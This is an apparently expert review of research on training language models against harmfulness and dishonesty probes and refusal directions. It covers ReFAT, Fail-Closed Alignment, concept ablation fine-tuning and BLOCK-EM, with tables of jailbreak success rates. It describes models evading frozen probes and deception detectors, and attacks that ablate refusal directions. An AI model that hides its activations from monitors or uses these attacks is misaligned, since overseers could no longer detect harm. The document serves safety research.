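With frozen probes, the hinge loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score of the answers to 100 test requests stayed above 0.40. StrongREJECT uses a second model to rate from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The loss fell because of the common shift described earlier, in which probe scores dropped for harmful and harmless answers alike until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary.

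Refitting the probe stops the model from keeping the loss low by shifting every score equally. Suppose harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2. Against a frozen probe, a shift that lowers every score by 3 brings the hinge loss to zero. But the labelled answers used to refit the probe shift too, so the boundary moves with them and harmful answers score 2 again. To keep the loss low, training has to make the model's own answers look more like the harmless examples, for instance by changing what the model writes, or make the labelled examples hard to tell apart.

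The next table gives harmfulness scores on 40 other requests. For each run, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the least harmful answers on the first 100 requests, provided it kept 95% of the model's general ability.

| Model and probe | Direct request | With an adversarial suffix | With a prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
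| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abliterated Llama, before training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Refitting has a large advantage in both models, for both linear and nonlinear probes. I would not read much into the differences between the refitted versions. Each result comes from one main training run, and when the researchers rescored the same checkpoints on the same 40 direct requests in a separate experiment, scores differed by up to 0.16. In Llama, the updated polytope did better than the updated linear probe, but the linear probe did better when both were retrained from scratch, scoring 0.10 compared with 0.22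 for the polytope.

The attacks in the table were not adapted to this defence. Optimising against a monitor can defeat it, so the researchers present the robustness results as a proof of concept, not as evidence that the models are secure.

#### How far did the harmfulness direction move?

The weight vectors of the refitted linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. The researchers think the probes were following a harmfulness direction that moved as the model changed. That is plausible, but some of the rotation may come from the fitting itself.

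In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten toxicity probes on one unchanged model, each with a different sample of 500 answers. The average cosine between their weight vectors was only 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers reused the same labelled answers each time, so sampling can't explain the rotation they saw. But their 50 updates of 2,000 steps add up to 20 times as many steps as the initial fitting, and a probe could rotate considerably in that many steps even on an unchanged model. The right baseline would be to refit a probe on an unchanged model for the same number of steps.

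### Safe scores without refusals

The models' near-zero harmfulness scores rarely reflected explicit refusals, which made up at most 1% of answers at the chosen checkpoints of the updated runs. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, describing a "bomb" as a very tasty dish. Other answers, such as a program with a placeholder comment in place of the harmful code, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share of answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text that repeated a phrase or counted upwards without end.

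All of these get low harmfulness scores, and the tests of general ability don't contain the requests that trigger them. The models refused at most 6% of harmless requests that sound harmful. So the training clearly reduced help with harmful requests, but part of the reduction came from damaging the model's ability to respond to them coherently. Circuit breaking has a similar effect.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 abstract, also reports that the models don't refuse explicitly, although its title seems to suggest otherwise. It uses "natural refusals" to mean harmless reinterpretations and enthusiastic changes of subject. The September paper gives a figure for explicit refusals and also reports broken text, which the abstract doesn't mention.

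The abstract and the September paper very probably report the same project. They share the three ways of treating the probe, the KL term, the unusual choice of starting models and the explanation for why frozen probes fail. This is an inference, since the September paper does not cite the abstract, but it would be a mistake to count their agreement as an independent replication.

#### Honesty

The honesty experiment produced coherent answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 steps against probes at layers 20 to 35. These probes were trained on examples in which a model had been instructed to lie. The researchers tested the results with MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. Given a prompt for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a suppressed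 discovery, while a trained version objected that the dinosaur was real.

The share of cases in which the model did not contradict its belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with the nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with a polytope of linear probes. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each run's most honest checkpoint using the same 100 prompts on which they report the result, and a score from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. They report honesty results only for refitted probes. A frozen probe might have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that refitting caused the improvement.

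### What a new probe can still read

The researchers fitted new linear probes to the models after training. For harmfulness, these reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 in the models trained against updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. New harmfulness probes also worked in the models trained against frozen probes, so training had moved the information without erasing it.

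Each figure is for the best layer, so it could hide losses at other layers. According to the ICML abstract, a new probe separates harmful from harmless activations at every layer. In the September paper, some later layers became harder to probe when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch after every update. A monitor that relied on one of those layers could get worse even though the best layer still worked.

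These tests used held-out answers from the same datasets as the training probes. On three other kinds of data for each property, reported in an appendix, AUC changed by between −0.06 and +0.02, which makes it less likely that the property survived only on familiar examples. However, a dishonesty probe fitted on instructed lies was already poor at detecting the lies in MASK, which are closer to those that people might actually pressure a model into telling. Its AUC there was 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

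The main harmfulness test ran answers from a dataset through the trained model instead of having the model write its own. The results show that the model still encodes harm when it reads harmful text, but they are weaker evidence that a monitor would catch harmful answers the model writes itself.

The researchers show one of the trained Llama's own answers, a dessert recipe in which a new probe scores the word "bomb" highest. They see this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could also mean that the probe responds to vocabulary, as Mishra and colleagues suspected harmfulness probes do when applied to requests.

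### Further changes to the trained models

The researchers then applied abliteration to the trained checkpoints. Abliteration raised the harmfulness score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. In the models trained against updated probes, the score changed by −0.03 to +0.07. Models trained against retrained probes were less resistant, and three of the four scores rose by 0.18 to 0.22.

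The small effect in the first group isn't very surprising. The abliteration software tries 200 settings and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals without changing the model too much. If a model almost never refuses outright, there are few refusals to remove. The result shows that the safer behaviour doesn't depend on an ordinary refusal direction, but it could still depend on some other single direction.

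Ordinary fine-tuning did far more damage. The researchers trained four of the Llama checkpoints on 400 harmless conversations (75 weight updates), with three random seeds. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained against the updated polytope, and from 0.08 to 0.91 in the one trained against retrained linear probes. In the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model became harmful, including the original.

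The researchers suggest that the probe training was a small update on top of an abliterated model, and that further training easily overrode it. They did not test this. Fine-tuning an abliterated Llama that had learned safer answers through DPO would help show whether the weakness comes from the starting model or from the probe objective.

This experiment is the closest the work comes to a second stage of training, and it measured only behaviour. A probe fitted before the 400 conversations might still have worked afterwards, as Cao and colleagues found for harmfulness probes at the end of the request. But for a developer planning several rounds of training, the result means that the gains from training against a probe in one round may disappear in the next, even if the next round is unrelated.

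### Training against several probes

Wehner and Fritz tested whether a varied set of probes is harder to evade than a single probe. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a base model, to respond less toxically to toxic comments. Their probes read the average activation over an answer at layer 20.

They used the probes in two ways. For DPO, the original model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers with the lowest and highest probe scores became the preferred and rejected ones. As a comparison, an ordinary text classifier did the ranking. For SFT, they trained the model on toxic comments with an added penalty:

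$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(\mathbf{h})$$

Here $p_{\text{probe}}$ is a frozen probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity. "Held-out" probes in the table below are frozen probes that were not used in the training.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
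| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of answers were toxic, and all three versions of DPO reduced this share. The SFT penalty made at most a small difference (38% versus 35%, or three answers out of 100). Every result comes from one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe their measurements as noisy.

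They conclude that DPO with probes preserves readability, perhaps because the model has to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. I don't think the experiment shows this. The probes ranked the answers before training began, using the original model's activations, and never scored the model during training. DPO therefore gave the model no reward for changing its activations to evade them. The model learned only from pairs of texts, just as it did with the classifier. The results are weak evidence about what happens when a probe's score feeds directly into the loss.

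The low AUC of 0.770 for refitted probes after classifier-based DPO is also odd, since the held-out frozen probes did better on the same model. A shortage of toxic examples could explain it. Only 11% of the answers were still toxic, so a sample of 500, the size used for the original probes, would contain about 55 toxic ones. Anyone who refits a probe on a model's own answers will have this problem, because successful training leaves fewer toxic answers. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers avoided it by using a fixed set of labelled answers.

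The SFT results are more relevant to evasion because the gradient passes through the probe. With one probe, the training probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Refitted probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the scores mostly shrank but kept their order, which would be a milder case of the shift seen with frozen harmfulness probes.

Using ten probes instead of one made no clear difference in SFT. With DPO, the held-out AUC was higher for ten probes, but this is weak evidence because each setup had only one noisy run. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can refit a probe has little need for a set of them. They also cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that models trained with reinforcement learning evaded standard linear probes, while probes that use attention or take the maximum over tokens were harder to evade.

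#### Why held-out probes can move too

Keeping some probes out of training doesn't isolate them from its effects. Suppose $n$ training probes have weight vectors of length one, the cosine between any two is $\rho$, and a held-out probe has the same cosine with each of them. If training pushes activations against the average of the $n$ vectors, the cosine between that push and the held-out probe's vector has size

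$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}}$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, as in Wehner and Fritz's probes, this is 0.25 for one training probe and 0.44 for ten. A push of the same length would therefore shift the held-out probe's scores almost twice as far when training uses ten probes instead of one, because probes for the same property have something in common and a varied set of training probes captures more of it. The AUC could stay high, but a fixed threshold would become less reliable.

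### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some people think developers should not train on such signals at all. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defended research on the practice in 2026, and the Zurich and Tübingen researchers agree with him that more experiments are needed on both its benefits and its risks.

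The argument against training on a model's activations is that it can undermine interpretability as a check. A developer who trains only on the model's answers can still inspect its activations to see whether those answers are misleading. If the developer also trains on the activations, a good reading may mean that the model behaves well or that training has broken the tool, and the tool can't show which. For example, the frozen harmfulness probes detected almost no harm while the models continued to give harmful answers.

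One reason to study training against probes is that every training objective, including those based on a model's answers, is an imperfect substitute for what developers want. Activations might also reveal differences that outputs don't, such as whether a model is honest in general or only when it recognises a test. Nor will training necessarily teach the model to evade the probe. Gradient descent tends towards whatever change lowers the loss most easily, which may sometimes be better behaviour.

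Refitting the probe during training is more likely to work than keeping it frozen, but also more likely to do lasting damage to monitoring if it goes wrong. Once a model has moved its activations past a frozen probe, the hinge loss is zero and the training pressure stops. The behaviour is still bad, but an auditor can fit a new probe and find it. With refitting, this kind of evasion lowers the loss only temporarily, so the pressure continues until the behaviour improves or new probes can no longer read the property.

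In the 50-step harmfulness runs, behaviour changed a great deal but readability changed only a little. This is evidence against the claim that such training must destroy monitoring. It is much weaker evidence about long training, because a small loss at some layers after 50 steps could grow. The KL term may also have kept the activations readable by limiting how far the model could change. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), as summarised on the *All Publications* page of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports a related result. Some models trained against deception detectors in a coding environment changed their internal representations, and others wrote deceptive text with justifications that got past the detector. A sufficiently strong KL term combined with the detector penalty suppressed both kinds of evasion.

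Refitting on a fixed set of examples is particularly vulnerable to evasion through new kinds of text. It adjusts the probe to changes in how the model encodes those examples, but the probe never learns from deceptive answers unlike any of them. A developer can read new answers and label the harmful ones, but labelling deceptive answers is much harder because the developer may not know which are lies. The favourable results on harmfulness may therefore reflect an easier case than deception.

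Researchers could make progress on the harder case by planting a deceptive behaviour in models, because they would then know when it occurs without relying on a probe. They could train against refitted probes for thousands of steps instead of 50, with ordinary fine-tuning in between, and see whether the behaviour disappears before new probes stop finding it.

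## Repeatedly finding a direction and training the model not to depend on it

A developer can ablate a known direction during training instead of training against a probe's score. If the model learns not to depend on that direction, anyone who wants to repeat the procedure has to find another one.

### Ablation as an imitation of an attack

Yu and colleagues based refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) on evidence that jailbreaks work largely by shifting activations away from refusal. They collected successful attacks of four kinds on three chat models and measured how each kind moved the average activation at the end of the request. The cosine similarity between these shifts and the reversed refusal direction was well above chance. When the researchers reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. Ablating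 the direction during training therefore imitates much of what an attack does to the activations, and it takes less compute than searching for an attack.

The pseudocode confirms that the program recomputes each layer's direction every four training steps and ablates the latest directions on a random half of the steps. The text describes drawing a fresh random sample of prompts for each new direction, but the pseudocode uses the current batch. The real program probably followed the text, because Gemma's batches held only 8 examples, too few for the stated 32 prompts per class.

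A run on Llama 3 8B would go through roughly 40 to 80 directions, depending on how one counts the batch size. These directions are not a reliable record of drift, because different samples of prompts would give different directions even if the model had not changed. By the noise formula given earlier for refusal directions, two separate samples of 32 prompts per class would give directions with a cosine of about 0.8 in an unchanged model with 4,096 dimensions and class means 32 standard deviations apart. If the means were 16 standard deviations apart, the cosine would be 0.5.

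The table gives attack success before and after ReFAT, and the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Rewording by another model | Ablation | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27% → 13% | 30% → 12% | 53% → 10% | 97% → 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% → 17% | 70% → 22% | 86% → 21% | 92% → 88% |
| Gemma 7B | 61% → 12% | 38% → 9% | 93% → 19% | 89% → 89% |

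After refusal training on the same data without ablation, the ablation attack still succeeded 44 to 70% of the time, so suppressing the direction during training made a real difference. Over-refusal stayed low, with at most 6 refusals among 5,700 exam questions. Some suffixes still worked by pushing Llama into Italian or slang, which is very different from the English instructions used to compute the direction.

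These results call for some caution. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* leaves ReFAT out of its comparisons because ReFAT had no official implementation and the researchers could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

### When the old direction stops working but a new one does

Xie and colleagues kept the original model's direction throughout training. They varied the probability $p$ of ablating each layer, and of ablating each token within a chosen layer. After training, they attacked Llama 3 8B by ablating either the original direction or one computed from the trained model.

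| $p$ | Attack success, original direction | Attack success, new direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At $p = 0.3$, ablating the old direction almost never worked, but the model still depended on a single direction that anyone could find by searching again. Testing only the old direction would have made the defence look far better than it was. Llama 2 7B showed a milder version of this at $p = 0.5$, where ablating the original direction had 0% success and ablating the new one had 36.9%. In Llama 3, stronger ablation removed the dependence on both directions but made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

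When Xie and colleagues instead recomputed the direction during training, ablating the new model's own direction succeeded 75.8% of the time and prefilling attacks succeeded 76.2% of the time. Training on harmful openings had reduced prefilling success to 3.0% even without ablation, so the recomputed version either lacked those examples or had another problem. Its poor result may therefore not mean that a fixed direction is better.

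Using a fixed direction may also leave the model more vulnerable than these figures suggest. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested two attacks on Llama 3 trained with Xie and colleagues' method. Ablating a newly computed difference of means succeeded 16.0% of the time, and ablating a direction optimised by gradient descent succeeded 37.5% of the time. The Fail-Closed method therefore searches for another direction after each stage of training.

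### Ten rounds of searching and suppressing

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* takes its name from safety systems that default to denial when a part breaks. Its training is the closest thing so far to the full loop of interpreting a model, training it and interpreting it again. Round $k$ has four steps:

1. Compute a difference of means in the current model. Then adjust it by gradient descent until adding it causes refusal and ablating it prevents refusal.
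2. Add this direction to all the earlier ones, and compute perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole set. These form the columns of $Q_k$.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while removing everything in that span at every layer and token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - Q_k Q_k^\top \mathbf{h}$$

4. Start the next round with the resulting model.

Step 3 also uses 4,700 harmless prompts, without ablation. A KL term keeps the model's predictions on these close to the original model's, so it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The original model also wrote the refusals, so the model being trained doesn't have to learn a new style.

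The loop always runs for ten rounds and doesn't test whether another refusal direction exists. The search returns the candidate with the lowest loss, and a candidate counts as new if its component outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than $10^{-5}$. A unit vector less than a thousandth of a degree from that span can therefore count as new, even though it is almost entirely a combination of earlier directions.

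After the tenth round, the researchers keep whichever checkpoint has the lowest attack success rate on 50 held-out prompts, even if it isn't the last one. In Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate across four attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round.

The next table compares the original models with the selected checkpoints. Attack success is averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, and general accuracy over six standard benchmarks.

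| Model | Attack success | Harmful-sounding harmless requests answered | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

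Robustness improved greatly with little loss of general ability, though two models became noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless requests. This reluctance was measured on only 50 requests, so one answer shifts a model's score by 2 points. Attacks succeeded an average of 2.1% of the time against LAT and 1.6% against this method, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the LAT models answered only 77.6% of harmless requests, averaged over these requests and ordinary ones, compared with 88.5% for this method. Even with this method, prefilling succeeded more than 80% of the time on Llama 3, and reversing the order of the words succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

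### How many of the ten directions lasted?

Each model had ten directions, one from each round. To test whether the directions still worked after training, the researchers added each one to the final model's activations on harmless prompts. They also checked whether the model's activations along each direction were higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

| Model | Compliance below 80% when added | Below 50% | Below 10% | Significantly more active on harmful prompts |
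|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 of 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 of 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 of 10 | 2 | 2 | 7 of 10 |

About half of the directions could still cause refusal. The 80% threshold is lenient, since a direction passes if it makes the model refuse slightly more than a fifth of ordinary harmless requests. Only two or three directions per model caused refusal almost every time.

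The ten directions went through different amounts of training. The first was found in the original model, so it could go through up to ten rounds, but the tenth could go through only one. Yet in Llama 3 the five oldest directions were the most active, with cosines of 0.07 to 0.08 to the activations on harmful prompts, while the other five were close to zero. Eight directions passed the significance test, so at least three of the later five passed with very little activity. The count of seven or eight therefore overstates how many directions a monitor could use.

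The researchers suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that a direction can't capture. Another possible explanation is the loose test for new directions. The researchers examined only the part of each direction perpendicular to all earlier ones, which could be little more than noise if a later search mostly found the old directions again.

The persistence results also don't include each direction's effect in the model where the search found it. A direction that fails in the final model may have lost its effect or never had much, so the results don't show how much effect directions lose per round.

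#### Robust, but harder to explain

Ablating all ten directions together in the final Llama 3 raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. This is a strong result for a defence, although the last round had trained the model to refuse under that ablation. The result also means that someone who knows all ten directions still doesn't know what makes the model refuse without them.

A simpler version of the method ablated only the newest direction in each round. Ablating all ten directions in the resulting model raised attack success from 0% to 97%, so together they accounted for nearly all of the refusal. The model had probably resumed using earlier directions whenever training stopped suppressing them. In Gemma 2 2B, the simpler version left the model about five times as vulnerable to jailbreaks as the full method did. The known directions therefore explained refusal less well in the model whose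 training was more robust.

New directions had also become harder to find. In the four models tested this way, ablating a newly optimised direction after training succeeded 17.0% of the time in Llama 3 and at most 1.5% of the time in the other three. Before training, the same kind of attack had succeeded 44 to 93% of the time.

### Fixed directions while the model learns a task

Concept ablation fine-tuning is meant to teach a model a task without also teaching it something unwanted. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way. To prevent the unwanted learning, they looked for directions in the change in its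 activations, or among SAE latents, and picked those that seemed to represent unwanted concepts such as crime or violence. Then they went back to the original model and fine-tuned it while ablating these directions.

The ablation also blocks the gradient along these directions, so training doesn't push the model to write more strongly along them. This may be why the finished model can run without ablation. The method reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both models could still write insecure code. Stopping ordinary training earlier was less effective for the same amount of insecure code, and so was ablating random directions.

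kh4dien and colleagues also tested multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue in every training example, such as a link between gender and profession. When the cue pointed the wrong way in the test, ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed on a task that required telling two similar grammatical concepts apart, because the researchers could not isolate a direction for each.

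#### Could these directions go stale?

The directions come from a finished model, but they have to represent the unwanted concepts throughout a different training run. The ablation changes that run because it creates pressure to encode the same concepts elsewhere. kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to work around the ablation, but their published summary reports only behaviour after training, so it doesn't establish whether the directions kept representing those concepts.

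A similar method gives more reason for concern. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 SAE latents at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. They penalised the model when fine-tuning moved those latents in the harmful direction:

$$\lambda\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(0,\, f_k - f_k^{0})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(0,\, f_k^{0} - f_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $f_k$ is a latent's activity, $f_k^0$ is its activity in the original model, and $K^+$ and $K^-$ contain the latents whose activity increases and decreases with misalignment, respectively. In one pass through bad financial advice data, the strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%. But misalignment returned with longer training, reaching about 32% after two passes with a weaker penalty. The penalty's value stayed near zero, much as the hinge loss did when models evaded frozen probes.

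Ustaomeroglu and Qu think the model began using other features, rather than that the old latents changed meaning. Their evidence is mixed. The SAE still reconstructed activations well, but that doesn't show that the latents kept their meaning. Replacing the layer-20 activations of each generated token with the original model's removed the misalignment completely. This shows that the later layers didn't produce it by themselves, but it fits either explanation. A more direct test would be to steer the misaligned model with the original 20 latents and see whether they still work. The researchers' comparison of old and new latents instead used the old latents' scores from the initial selection.

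Searching again found new latents that could control misalignment, with an average effect about 60% as large as that of the old ones. Blocking a set of 100 old and new latents kept misalignment lower over several passes than blocking the original 20. This supports repeated searching, but that set was also five times as large. In single-pass tests, the source of the latents made little difference once the researchers accounted for set size.

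One paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), reports a contrary result. Nadaf extracted a few directions from a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning and ablated them throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while ablating random directions left them at 27.5%. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so the ablation may have prevented it from learning the task at all. The result comes from a single model and doesn't show that fixed directions remain valid in a model that does learn the task.

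### Old findings or new searches?

The methods depend on earlier findings to different degrees.

| Method | Directions during training | Must old findings stay true? | Must new searches succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Replaced every four steps | No | Yes, dozens of times |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | One more added each round | Not necessarily | Yes, once per round |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Fixed before training | Yes, until training ends | No |

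In Fail-Closed Alignment, a direction the model no longer uses does little harm as long as the next search finds what the model now uses. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that findings last. The old directions are still kept in the ablation because the model could otherwise return to them. Concept ablation fine-tuning doesn't repeat the search, so a concept that moves outside the ablated directions can influence training again without anyone noticing.

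Repeated searching works only if there is a way to tell when a search has failed. A method that always returns its best candidate will still produce a direction in the tenth round, even if the model no longer depends on one. The sensible check is to require each new direction to pass both the addition and the ablation test before training on it, and to stop searching or change the kind of search when none passes.

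None of the published tests of the three methods track an SAE dictionary, or a probe for an unrelated property such as truthfulness, through successive rounds, so they provide no evidence of how often such tools would need refitting. Fail-Closed Alignment would be convenient for testing this, because each run already saves a checkpoint after every round. Researchers could apply the original model's probes and SAE to all ten checkpoints, and test every direction in every checkpoint. A second run with the same ten rounds of refusal training but no ablation would separate the effect of suppressing directions from the effect of further training.
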